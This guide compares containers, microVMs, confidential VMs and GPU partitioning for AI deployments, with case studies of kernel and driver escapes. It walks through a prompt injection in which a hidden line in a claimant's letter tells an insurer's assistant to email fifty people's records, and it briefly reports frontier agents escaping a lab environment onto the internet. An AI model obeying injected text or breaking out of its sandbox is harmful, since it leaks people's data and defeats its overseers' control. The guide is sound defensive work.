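# Choosing Isolation for AI Deployments: Containers, Trusted Execution Environments and GPU Partitions

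## Containers, trusted execution environments and GPU partitions: what each keeps apart

Isolation means keeping one program's data and code apart from everyone else's on the same machine. AI systems need it because their hardware is expensive and often shared. A company may rent part of a cloud provider's server to run a language model that handles text from its customers and code from its suppliers. The three most common isolation methods in these deployments are containers, trusted execution environments (TEEs) and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Containers restrict what a program can reach on its host machine. TEEs are regions that the processor closes off, even to the people who run the machine. MIG divides one graphics processor, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, into separate parts.

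Engineers designed containers, trusted execution environments and GPU partitions to protect against different attackers, so an organisation cannot rank them from weak to strong. To choose among them, it has to know which attackers it is worried about and where its data is exposed.

### Where a prompt lies unencrypted

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer pastes a claimant's medical letter into an internal assistant, which runs on rented cloud machines, and asks whether the policy covers the treatment. The application encrypts the connection, so someone tapping the network learns almost nothing. But the encryption often ends at a gateway that the provider runs. The provider then forwards readable text to the model server, the program that queues requests and feeds them to the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic,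 the developer of the Claude models, contrasts this with end-to-end encryption, where only a TEE can decrypt the prompt.

The model server holds the letter in CPU memory, turns it into numbers and copies them across the link to the GPU's memory, where the model's weights are already stored. As the GPU works, it also stores a KV cache, the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. An attacker who reads that cache can learn a good deal about the letter. A readable copy is hard to avoid at this stage because the arithmetic needs the actual values. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, puts the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules them out for a chat assistant.

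Then the model calls a tool to search the policy database, and the request copies part of the letter into another program's memory. Afterwards the application writes the conversation to a log. The log may be encrypted on disk, but any service that reads it needs the key.

So the letter is readable at the gateway, in CPU memory, on the link to the GPU, in GPU memory, in the tool and in whatever service opens the log. Security specialists classify data as at rest (on disk), in transit (on the network) or in use (in memory). Ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but not in memory. A cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' ordinary virtual machines without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

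### Four attackers

The most familiar threat is a neighbouring tenant. A tenant is a customer, department or user whose data and code must stay apart from those of others on the same hardware. In principle, each tenant can reach only its own data and code. In practice, a tenant can sometimes pick up information about another through a side channel, which is a leak through timing or another physical effect. ANSSI notes that a tenant that breaks out of its isolated environment may gain administrator privileges.

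Hostile code inside the workload does not have to cross an isolation boundary to get in, because the organisation put it there. It may be a tampered software library, a third-party plugin, or a script that the model wrote and the application ran without checking. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of maliciously crafted shell commands succeeded on agents that ran commands without isolation.

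The next attacker is the operator, who administers the physical machine and its host software. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American research non-profit, defines this attacker as a malicious insider at the cloud provider or anyone who has gained privileged access to the infrastructure. Treating the two alike makes sense because an intruder who takes over the host can do everything the operator can. An attacker with physical access to the hardware is harder to defend against. ANSSI lists this attacker separately, and the processor vendors exclude physical attacks from their TEE guarantees.

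The last attacker needs no account or code on the machine, only text that the model will read. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this weakness to how language models work. A database engine can keep commands strictly separate from data, but a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between the user's request and a sentence in an attachment. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

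### The boundaries

A container is a group of processes with its own restricted view of files, network and resources. NIST's *Application Container Security Guide*, from the US standards agency, describes containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. Much of their popularity comes from the packaging, which lets a team bundle a model server with its libraries and run the same bundle anywhere. Every container on a machine shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel or a device driver can therefore let code escape the container. The *GPUBreach* report from heise online describes hostile GPU code gaining full control of a host through flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers.

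A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor creates VMs and divides the real hardware among them. Code that compromises a VM's kernel must still get through the hypervisor to reach the host. VMs use more resources and start more slowly than containers.

MicroVMs narrow that difference. A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine that omits most of an ordinary VM's simulated devices but still gives the workload its own kernel. MicroVMs suit short jobs that aren't fully trusted, such as running a script the model has just written.

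Unlike these enclosures, a TEE is meant to hide data from the operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that no other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, can obtain. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, uses the term "confidential computing" for protecting data in use inside a hardware-based, attested TEE. Early TEEs enclosed only part of a program, so developers had to restructure their applications. Most teams deploying AI now look to the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE that encloses a whole VM and runs existing applications unchanged. CVMs are built on AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. The prompt also has to reach the GPU, so a CVM needs a confidential GPU, which runs in a mode that blocks the host from the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the CVM.

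Attestation lets a remote customer check that a trusted execution environment is genuine and running the expected code. The hardware produces a signed report containing the processor model, the firmware version and a measurement of the running code (a hash that changes if the code changes). The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip vendor and that the measurement matches the expected one. A key broker, the service that holds the decryption keys, releases them only after both checks pass. The customer can use the report to confirm which code is running, but not whether that code is trustworthy. Forough and colleagues point out that if someone poisons a model's weights before the measurement, the model will still pass attestation.

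NVIDIA's MIG divides one GPU in hardware into up to seven instances. Each gets its own compute units and, according to NVIDIA's documentation, its own path through the memory system, with separate cache banks and memory controllers. Administrators choose the sizes. On a GB200, NVIDIA's current specification allows two instances with 93 GB of memory each, four with 46 GB or seven with 23 GB. MIG is as much a tool for predictable speed as for security, because without it a job that uses too much memory bandwidth slows the other jobs on the GPU.

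### Which way each boundary faces

Buyers most often misunderstand what each mechanism protects, and from what. A container protects the host from the workload, a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the workload from the host, and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitioning protects workloads sharing a GPU from each other.

*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, is part of the Linux kernel's documentation and compares two threat models. Linux developers have traditionally trusted the hardware and worried about attacks on the kernel from user programs or over a network. Confidential computing also treats the host as a possible attacker, one that controls nearly every device the guest virtual machine communicates with. The host still allocates processor time and memory and can stop the guest at any time, so Reshetova and Bilbao leave denial of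 service out of their threat model.

A container that a company locks down with great care still leaves its memory open to the cloud provider's administrators. Conversely, a TEE will conceal whatever runs inside it, and if that includes a malicious plugin then the plugin enjoys the same privacy as the medical letters. ANSSI makes the point with duller examples: a TEE does nothing for an application with weak passwords or a hole in its database queries. (A CVM does remain a virtual machine, so the hypervisor still confines the guest as before. The TEE adds protection in the other direction.)

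The table sets the boundaries against the four attackers.

| Boundary | Neighbouring tenant | Hostile code inside the workload | Operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Partial; all tenants depend on one kernel | Partial; holds until the code finds a kernel or driver flaw | None | None |
| Virtual machine or microVM | Strong, apart from side channels and hypervisor flaws | Strong for the host; none for data in the same VM | None | None |
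| CVM with attestation | As for a VM, with memory encryption as a further layer | As for a VM | Strong against casual or opportunistic reading of memory, weaker against a targeted attack; none against shutdown | None |
| Confidential GPU, used with a CVM | Extends the CVM's protection to GPU memory | None | Extends the CVM's protection to GPU memory, with the same limits | None |
| MIG | Separate GPU memory and cache; some timing leaks remain | None, beyond capping its share of the GPU | None | None |

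In the hostile code column, every favourable entry assumes that the code and the data it targets are in separate enclosures. A plugin that shares a container with the medical letters can read them without escaping the container, and moving the plugin to a microVM helps only if the letters are not moved with it.

Vendors and critics disagree about the operator column. Vendors often present a CVM as equivalent to running on one's own premises. ANSSI disagrees, because researchers have regularly broken these protections over the past ten years. It recommends turning CVMs on wherever a provider offers them, because they make snooping harder, but tells customers not to rely on them against a provider they consider hostile. That seems right for most buyers, since a CVM protects well against a curious administrator or an intruder with temporary access but is a poor substitute for choosing a trustworthy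 provider.

MIG's isolation between neighbouring tenants is also incomplete. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues) showed that small timing changes can reveal what a model in another instance is doing. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reported further leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, where tenants in separate containers share one GPU driver. NVIDIA told the PAGE404 team that it does not consider the leakage a security issue.

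### What a hijacked model can still do

Every entry in the table's last column is "None", and the insurer's assistant shows why. Suppose the assistant can also email replies to claimants, and the person who wrote the medical letter has added a line in white type on the white page telling it to attach the last fifty claims to its reply. The insurer runs the model on an attested CVM with a confidential GPU that no other customer shares, and runs each tool in its own container.

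If the model follows the instruction in the hidden line, it uses the valid credentials the insurer gave it to retrieve fifty people's medical records from the claims database, then emails them to a stranger. This can happen even though every boundary works as designed. The email tool's container lets the message through because the tool is meant to send email, and the TEE keeps the exchange private from the cloud provider.

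Forough and colleagues point out that trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not by themselves stop an agent hijacked by prompt injection from leaking data through its own outputs or tool calls. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants were trying hard to win, so these rates do not show how likely an average document is to hijack an average assistant. Still, even 0.5% is one attempt in 200, and an attacker can easily send more documents.

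Newer models resist prompt injection better but are not immune. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the lowest (best) score yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including a Gemini 4 model, though PromptArmor is a security vendor with an obvious interest in that result.

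David C advises designers to assume that the model can be fooled, and to count the possible damage as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Isolation can reduce that damage a little. For example, a tool container with no route to the internet gives a hijacked model one less way to reach outside systems. Most of the reduction has to come from granting less access and from enforcing that limit with ordinary code outside the model. David C also passes on the rule that a model reading text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Under that rule, the assistant could have opened only the claimant's own claim file while the claimant's letter was in its context.

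## Choosing a starting tier: the questions to ask about a workload

The insurer's assistant consists of four programs: a model server, a tool that searches the policy database, a tool that sends email and a service that keeps the logs. They run different code and hold different data, so the insurer should choose boundaries for each separately.

Five questions are enough to reach a starting point. They begin with the code, because that answer decides how many separate enclosures there will be, and the other questions then apply to each enclosure. The outcome is an isolation tier, a named combination of boundaries in which a higher tier keeps the boundaries below it and adds more. Three tiers cover most cases:

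- **Container:** the workload runs in a locked-down container.
- **Own kernel:** that container runs inside a microVM or a similar sandbox.
- **Confidential:** the virtual machine becomes a CVM with attestation, plus a confidential GPU if the workload needs one.

MIG is a separate choice, because it only matters when several workloads share a GPU.

### 1. Who wrote the code that runs, and can a model write more of it?

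A container is enough to start with if the organisation's engineers wrote or reviewed all the code and nothing can add to it at run time. Code that comes from a supplier, or that a model writes at run time, needs its own kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes this rule for agents on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across a cluster of machines. Each sandbox should also hold no credentials and last for one session, since a sandbox kept for the next user can carry one person's data into another's work.

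Podala Narasimha gives no measurements, but two of the largest cloud providers have made a similar choice. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon offers Firecracker microVMs for AI-generated code and that Google uses gVisor, which handles most of a program's kernel requests itself so few reach the host. Cloudflare still relies mainly on containers.

The second half of the question is easy to get wrong. A model can write and run new code whenever one of its tools will run code, and a tool called "analyse spreadsheet" may well do that. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) lists tools that allow arbitrary code execution among four failures that the company's red team, which attacks systems before outsiders do, kept finding over six months. Someone has to check what each tool does rather than rely on its description.

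### 2. Who administers the machine, and may they see the data?

If the administrators are not allowed to see the data, the workload moves to the confidential tier, because ANSSI knows of no other hardware-based protection in commercial products against an administrator. Otherwise, the workload's tier does not change. An organisation that expects its provider to attack it needs another provider or its own hardware.

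A workload may need protection from two groups of people: the cloud provider's staff, who run the hypervisor, and the organisation's own staff, who run the cluster. Products differ in whether they protect against the second group. On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), the confidential boundary surrounds a whole node, or one machine in the cluster. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* warns that this does not protect a workload from authorised users with access to the node. The design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the workload its own confidential virtual machine (CVM), which also shuts out cluster and node administrators. A hospital that doesn't want its own IT department reading patient records needs the second design.

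The data also has to stay inside the trusted execution environment. ANSSI points out that most of the benefit disappears if the workload passes its data to the provider's own database or relies on the provider's key-management service, because the customer must then trust the provider anyway.

Turning on a CVM is fairly easy, and *Securing AI at Enterprise Scale* (Messenger and Kularathna, 2026) puts it in the first of Google's three deployment phases for sensitive workloads. Relying on one takes more work. When active attacks from the host are a real concern, ANSSI wants customers to attest everything from the firmware up and to harden the guest against the host. Moving one workload up a tier can also tie up a whole server. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, a host must have all of its GPUs in confidential mode or none, and a CVM that needs several GPUs must take every GPU on the machine.

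### 3. Who else uses the same kernel or GPU?

The question of who else uses the system needs separate answers for the kernel and the GPU, since two customers can each have a MIG instance and still share a kernel. If nobody else uses either, the question doesn't apply.

ANSSI considers ordinary virtual machines adequate protection against other tenants, so each tenant that runs its own code should get its own VM. Each VM can use either a MIG instance or a whole GPU. NVIDIA promises that MIG stops one client from affecting another's work or scheduling, which is enough for departments of one company. Customers who compete with one another may want whole GPUs because researchers have found timing leaks between MIG instances.

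Tenants who only send prompts to a shared model run no code of their own, so the model server has to keep their data apart. Giving each tenant a VM would mean a separate copy of the model for each one.

### 4. What credentials and outbound connections does the workload hold?

An isolation boundary doesn't stop an attacker who has a valid password. Podala Narasimha uses a test that Simon Willison popularised and Meta later formalised as the "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires three things in the same session: text from an untrusted source, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Removing any one of them means a successful prompt injection does much less damage. The insurer's assistant has all three (the claimant's letter, the claims database and the email tool). The easiest to remove is probably the assistant's ability to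 send email on its own, by having a claims handler send each message.

Administrators can block all outbound traffic by default and then allow named hosts. Podala Narasimha gives agents no route even to the cluster's own control interface. An agent has to send each request through a gateway that checks the request's arguments, and the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, an August 2026 NVIDIA post, explains that a narrow credential limits the harm an agent can do, but keeping the credential out of the agent's reach is a stronger protection. The red team's four recurring failures also included missing outbound controls and secrets in plain text.

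### 5. What would a leak or a wrong action cost?

Pricing these separately helps because they call for different spending. If a leak would be very expensive, the organisation should pay for more separation, such as a whole GPU instead of a MIG instance, or dedicated hardware instead of a shared host.

More isolation does little to protect against an agent's expensive mistakes. Those call for human approval, spending limits and reversible changes. In Podala Narasimha's framework, agents propose changes in version control, where a person can review them and roll them back. A rule in the cluster itself also rejects any agent's request to cut a service to zero running copies, even if an attacker steals the agent's token and bypasses the gateway.

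An organisation that worries more about outages than about an administrator snooping on its data may reasonably stay a tier lower. ANSSI notes that if the key broker runs outside the provider's cloud, a failure of the cloud, the broker or the link between them stops the whole system.

### A first pass over five workloads

The table gives starting points under common assumptions. The orchestrator agent in the last row is a model-driven agent that plans a task and delegates parts of it to subagents. The agent platform is the ordinary code that starts the orchestrator and its subagents.

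| Workload | Starting tier | Deciding reason | Move up if | Move down if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model serving inside one organisation | Container | The organisation chose the code, and the operator may see the data | The operator may not read prompts, or the weights belong to someone else: confidential | Already the lowest tier |
| Third-party plugin on sensitive data | Own kernel, with no stored credentials and only named outbound hosts | Outsiders wrote the code | The operator may not see the data either: a CVM for the plugin, apart from the model's | Engineers have reviewed a fixed version and it sees nothing sensitive: container |
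| Retrieval over classified documents | Confidential, on dedicated hardware | The cost of a leak | Readers hold different clearances: separate machines for each level | The rules let the provider's staff see the documents: own kernel |
| GPUs shared by several customers | Own kernel (one VM per customer), plus MIG | Customers run code and do not trust each other | Timing leaks matter: a whole GPU each. Customers distrust the operator: confidential, without MIG | Customers only send prompts: one shared model server |
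| Orchestrator agent and subagents | Own kernel for every agent that can run code; the agent platform holds the credentials | A model can write more code, and it has authority to act | The operator may not see the agents' data: confidential | A subagent only reads text and returns text: container |

Some workloads need protection in both directions, such as a supplier's plugin that handles records the cloud provider may not read. In November 2026 AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which it describes as giving each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine, with attestation and no operator access. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a research system that runs many agents inside one CVM and checks their actions against a policy there. The agents share a CVM because a host supports only about 500 CVMs.

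### Two published approaches, and a case that separates them

NVIDIA's August post sorts agent work into four profiles by how much authority the agent has, how much damage it could do and how likely it is to behave adversarially.

| Profile | Typical work | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Coding before production, with disposable data | No production credentials, a restricted network, recorded sessions |
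| Connected | Pre-production work with approved services | Short-lived identity, masked data, limits on rate and spending, full logs |
| Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access for one task only, independent checks, human approval of high-impact steps |
| Adversarial | Red-team runs, and frontier models without guardrails | No communication by default, automatic quarantine, the strongest isolation |

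The adversarial profile reflects recent events. According to the post, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had each reported that summer that frontier agents, running with reduced safeguards, had gone beyond their intended boundaries. Some of the agents found an unexpected way out of a lab environment and onto the open internet.

In their May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues start from the hardware and match each TEE to the deployments it suits. They reject any single ranking by security. Intel SGX, an older TEE that encloses part of a program, suits small components such as key-handling code. TDX and SEV-SNP suit whole cloud services, and Arm's TrustZone suits phones and embedded devices. They also advise enclosing the part of the system that carries the most valuable secrets, which need not be the whole system.

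A law firm might rent a cloud GPU to run a program that summarises documents about an unannounced merger. The program has almost no authority because it has no credentials for other systems and no outbound connections, but a leak of the documents could be ruinous.

No NVIDIA profile fits the summariser well. The isolated profile is meant for disposable data and the connected profile for masked data. The potential damage suggests using the production profile, but its human approvals and independent checks mostly guard against actions a summariser cannot take. None of the four profiles requires hiding memory from the cloud provider, the party the firm most needs to keep out.

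The survey's approach works much better here. The secrets are in the memory of the model server and the GPU, so the firm needs a CVM and a confidential GPU. The survey's approach would work badly in the reverse case, an agent that reads public status pages and can restart production servers. A TEE adds little there, and NVIDIA's production profile fits well. Using the survey for question 2 and NVIDIA's profiles for questions 4 and 5 makes sense, because a team that uses only one will probably miss half of its risks.

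### Two common errors

A TEE does not protect data from a malicious plugin running inside it. Suppose a company worries about a supplier's plugin and puts the whole assistant, plugin included, into an attested CVM. The plugin passes attestation along with everything else, so the key broker releases the keys and the plugin can read the decrypted records. NVIDIA says confidential computing does not stop malicious workload images, vulnerable code inside the enclosure or applications that log their own data. The CVM may also slow an investigation because it blocks the usual debugging tools. The company should have given the plugin its own kernel and cut its outbound connections, which is roughly what Google Cloud recommends for unverified third-party tools.

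MIG separates customers from each other, but the operator sets up that separation. In NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*, the hypervisor administrator, who has root access to the host, creates the instances. A customer who distrusts the operator therefore can't rely on MIG for protection from it.

NVIDIA's marketing makes this mistake easier, because it advertises MIG instances on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as isolated "with confidential computing". But in *MIG + Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user got an error when trying to turn on both, and someone confirmed in a reply that the combination was not supported. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that a newer NVIDIA white paper no longer listed several confidential tenants on one GPU, and the only person who answered had not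 tried it. Forum posts are weak evidence and newer releases may differ, so a buyer who needs both features should ask the supplier to demonstrate a MIG instance that passes attestation with confidential mode on. Without that demonstration, it is safer to assume that each customer needs a whole confidential GPU.

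## Running a workload in a container, or giving it its own kernel

Moving a workload from a container to its own kernel slows it somewhat and takes some engineering time. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on what containers on one machine still share and how often attackers have exploited it.

### What a container restricts

When the insurer starts its policy-search tool in a container, a program called the container runtime sets up the kernel's restrictions before the tool's code runs.

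Namespaces limit what the tool can see to its own processes, the files in its image plus whatever the team has attached, and its own network addresses and ports. A user namespace, which many installations don't enable, also translates accounts, so root (the administrator account) inside the container is an ordinary user outside it.

Control groups limit the resources the tool can use. The team might allow it two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and the kernel will kill a process if the container goes over its memory limit. These limits stop the tool from taking resources that other workloads need, but they don't keep data secret.

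Linux also splits root's authority into a few dozen separate powers called capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading new code into the kernel. The runtime drops most of these, so even a process running as root in the container can't use them.

The last layer is seccomp, a filter on system calls, which are the requests a program makes when it needs the kernel to open a file, send data or start another process. Linux has several hundred system calls, and most programs use only a fraction of them. Seccomp rejects forbidden calls before the kernel acts on them. Many systems add AppArmor or SELinux, which check actions deeper inside the kernel.

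### What containers still share

The shared kernel enforces all of these rules, so they stop binding an attacker who takes control of it.

Containers also share the page cache, where the kernel keeps one in-memory copy of each recently read file for the whole machine. Teams build container images in layers, and the runtime stores each distinct layer once to save space. If the insurer's search tool and a supplier's plugin use the same Debian layer, they read the same files on the host and therefore the same cached copies. This is normally harmless because a container that tries to change a file in a shared layer gets a private copy first.

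### How a container reaches a GPU

A model server also needs the GPU. Its libraries send requests to NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the host's kernel. By default, a container lacks both the device files that programs use to address the driver and libraries that match the driver's version. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit adds them as the container starts, using a helper program that runs on the host with high privileges.

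The container can now send requests to a large, complicated driver, and the GPUBreach attack showed that flaws in that driver can give an attacker control of the whole host. The helper is a second weak point because it runs outside the container's restrictions while it prepares an image that a stranger may have built. A mistake in the helper can give that stranger control of the host.

### Copy Fail

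On 29 April 2026 the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptography code. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) dates it to Linux 4.14, released in 2017. Any unprivileged user could write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file. By repeating the write, an attacker could insert their own code into a program that runs as root. The file on disk did not change, so integrity checks still passed.

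The attack crossed container boundaries through the shared page cache. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes two routes. In the first, a compromised container alters a cached file from a shared image layer, and a neighbouring container then runs the altered version. The two images can have different names and owners as long as they share that layer. In the second, the attacker reaches the host, which Im demonstrated by obtaining a root shell on a worker machine in Amazon's Kubernetes service.

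Default settings gave little protection. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) reports that neither the default Kubernetes seccomp filter nor the "Restricted" pod standard blocked the system call that the exploit needed. Docker (2026) had the same gap, and its fixes show how awkward system-call filtering can be. Version 29.4.2 of Docker Engine blocked the vulnerable interface, but programs could also reach it through an older call that passes its arguments by reference. Seccomp filters can't follow references, so Docker blocked the older call completely, which cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 restored the call and moved the block into AppArmor and SELinux, which check the request when the kernel carries it out. Hosts running neither remained exposed through the older call until their kernels were patched.

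User namespaces gave better but incomplete protection. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a lab test on rootless containers, which an ordinary user starts without administrator rights. The exploit produced a root prompt, but that "root" was an ordinary account on the host and couldn't change system files. According to a correction added a day later, containers built on the same image still shared cached files, so one job could poison a program that another would run. GNOME, the desktop project behind the test, was already considering a move to microVMs.

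A separate kernel stopped both routes. Im lists gVisor, Kata Containers and services that run each pod in its own microVM as effective, because none of them uses the host's page cache for the workload's files. (A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together.) Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) likewise report that Copy Fail affected both of Google's standard kinds of Kubernetes cluster, but not containers running in GKE Sandbox, its gVisor product.

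### Dirty Frag

Eight days after Copy Fail became public, Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws of the same type. One is in the kernel's code for IPsec, which many VPNs use, and the other is in code for a networked file system. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) warns that the flaws are independent, so disabling only one component leaves the other open to attack. When Ubuntu wrote its advice, nobody had published an exploit that escaped from a container, although Ubuntu considered one possible.

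Exposure varied much more than with Copy Fail. Google's Ubuntu nodes included the vulnerable file-system code, but its own node system did not. The IPsec flaw affected both, but exploiting it required a system call that Google's default filter blocks. Google Cloud's Autopilot clusters apply that filter automatically. On its Standard clusters, where the customer manages the machines, a container could be exposed if nobody had turned on the filter or if the team had given the container permission to administer networks.

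AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists another exposed configuration: systems that let unprivileged users create user namespaces. Rootless containers depend on that feature. So a setting that limited the damage from Copy Fail also met one of the conditions for exploiting Dirty Frag, and a team hardening its containers can't rely on one configuration to protect against every kernel flaw.

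*Dirty Frag*, by ShivamNayak11, reports a sandbox vendor's test of the public IPsec exploit in a Docker container and a Firecracker microVM. In the container, with seccomp on, the exploit gave root in under two seconds. It also gave root inside the microVM, but every attempt to reach the host from there failed, even though the microVM had started with more privileges than the container.

The vendor sells Firecracker sandboxes, and the container half of its test is weaker evidence than it seems. The password file, kernel boot settings and storage paths that it read as root can often be seen from inside a container, so reading them doesn't prove an escape. The result also conflicts with Google's statement that the default filter blocks this route, perhaps because the vendor and Google used different filters. The microVM half is more convincing because it fits how the exploit works. The exploit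 altered the page cache of the guest's kernel, and the host had a separate one.

### The 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit

CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in the toolkit's privileged helper, not in the kernel. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, explains that the helper accepted settings from the container image while running with the host's privileges. Someone who could get a malicious image onto a vulnerable machine could therefore run code there as root. Wiz demonstrated this with a three-line build file. NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July 2025.

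The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, with some exceptions. Wiz estimated that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable, and SC Media traces that figure to an analysis of more than 100,000 environments. To exploit the flaw, an attacker also had to get an image onto the machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* cites such prerequisites in rating the flaw "Important" and not "Critical", and Red Hat's own RHEL AI product avoided the flaw by using the toolkit in a different mode. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in its July 2025 assessment, which is included in the vulnerability record hosted by MITRE.

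The flaw probably posed little practical risk to a company that runs only images it built itself. But where a cloud provider's customers run their own images on shared GPU machines, it gave one customer a way to reach the data and models of all the others.

Whether a separate kernel would have helped depends on where the toolkit runs. If each customer has a virtual machine with the GPU attached and the toolkit installed inside it, a malicious image takes over only that customer's VM. gVisor offers less certain protection because the toolkit can still prepare the container on the host before the sandbox starts.

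A group of flaws from June 2026, for example, affected containerd, the program that starts containers on Google's clusters, and let anyone with permission to create pods run commands on the host. Google Cloud's bulletin feed, *GKE* (2026), warns that gVisor does not protect against the host takeovers, because containerd processes the malicious settings on the host before it starts the sandbox. Kata would presumably not have helped either if containerd was running on the host. The defence is to control who may create pods and which images they may use.

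Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, recommend virtualization or gVisor so that containers are never the only barrier. Both options are sound protection against kernel flaws, but a full VM for each customer is safer against flaws in the software that sets containers up.

### gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker

gVisor's kernel, which answers most of a workload's system calls itself, is an ordinary program running on the host. Kata Containers starts a lightweight VM for each pod, with a full Linux kernel inside, while Kubernetes continues to manage the pod as usual. Firecracker creates microVMs using KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Kata can use Firecracker underneath, so choosing one doesn't rule out the other.

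| | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A kernel running as an ordinary program | One VM per pod, managed like a container | A minimal microVM on KVM |
| Start-up | Close to an ordinary container | Slower, because a guest kernel has to boot | About 125 milliseconds in Amazon's 2020 figures |
| Main overhead | Slower system calls and file access | Memory for a guest kernel in each pod | Under 5 MB per microVM in the same figures, plus the guest's own memory |
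| GPU support | Yes, through the host's driver | Yes, by attaching a GPU to the VM | Not part of the original design; check the current release |

The Firecracker figures are six years old, come from its developer and are for a minimal microVM, so a team should time its own workload before choosing. Start-up time matters a great deal for an assistant that starts a fresh sandbox for each script, but hardly at all for a model server that takes a minute to load weights and then runs for weeks. Overhead also depends on the job. Under gVisor, a program that does long calculations may run at nearly full speed, while one that opens thousands of small files can slow down badly.

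GPU access weakens gVisor's boundary. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component that relays a program's GPU requests to the NVIDIA driver on the host. Programs run unmodified, which is convenient, but hostile code can still try to exploit a flaw in that driver. With Kata, the team can attach the GPU to the VM and run the driver inside the guest, so a driver flaw exposes the guest's kernel first. The VM then has that GPU to itself. (Kata can also run inside a TEE when the operator may not see the data.)

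It is often easiest to keep the GPU out of the sandbox. A script that adds up a spreadsheet doesn't need a GPU, and a plugin that needs the model can call the model server over the network. The insurer can then run the model server in a container with GPU access and put the less trusted code in gVisor or a microVM without GPU access.

Giving a workload its own kernel can also fail to isolate it. In July 2026 a researcher disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM that the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes as 16 years old. An attacker with root inside a VM could crash the host or take it over, along with every other VM on it. The attack also required nested virtualization, which lets a VM run other VMs inside it. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, advises operators to turn nested virtualization off until they can install the fix.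 Teams that run Kata or Firecracker inside rented VMs can't easily follow this advice because their setup depends on that feature.

Firecracker had two flaws of its own in the first four months of 2026. One was in the "jailer", a companion program that is a second line of defence if someone escapes from a microVM (AWS, *CVE-2026-1386*, 2026). The other affected an optional way of connecting virtual devices, and AWS (2026) confirmed that the default setting was safe. Both flaws show that microVM hosts need patching too, but neither gives much reason to prefer a plain container.

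### Is prompt patching enough?

Many administrators would argue that a team that patches quickly can keep using containers without giving each workload its own kernel, since all of these flaws have fixes. They have a good case, because attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, and patching the kernel fixes a flaw for every container on the machine. Google's bulletin listed fixed versions for Copy Fail on 4 May, five days after disclosure. A company that installed them that week and ran no outside code probably faced little risk.

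Other fixes took longer. The bulletins listed fixed versions of Google's own node operating system for Dirty Frag on 24 June, 48 days after Kim published it. Google announced Fragnesia, another container breakout, on 14 May, and fixed Ubuntu nodes appeared on 16 July. Customers had partial workarounds in the meantime, and those using GKE Sandbox were not exposed to either flaw. Installing a kernel patch also usually requires a reboot, which is easy to postpone on a busy GPU server.

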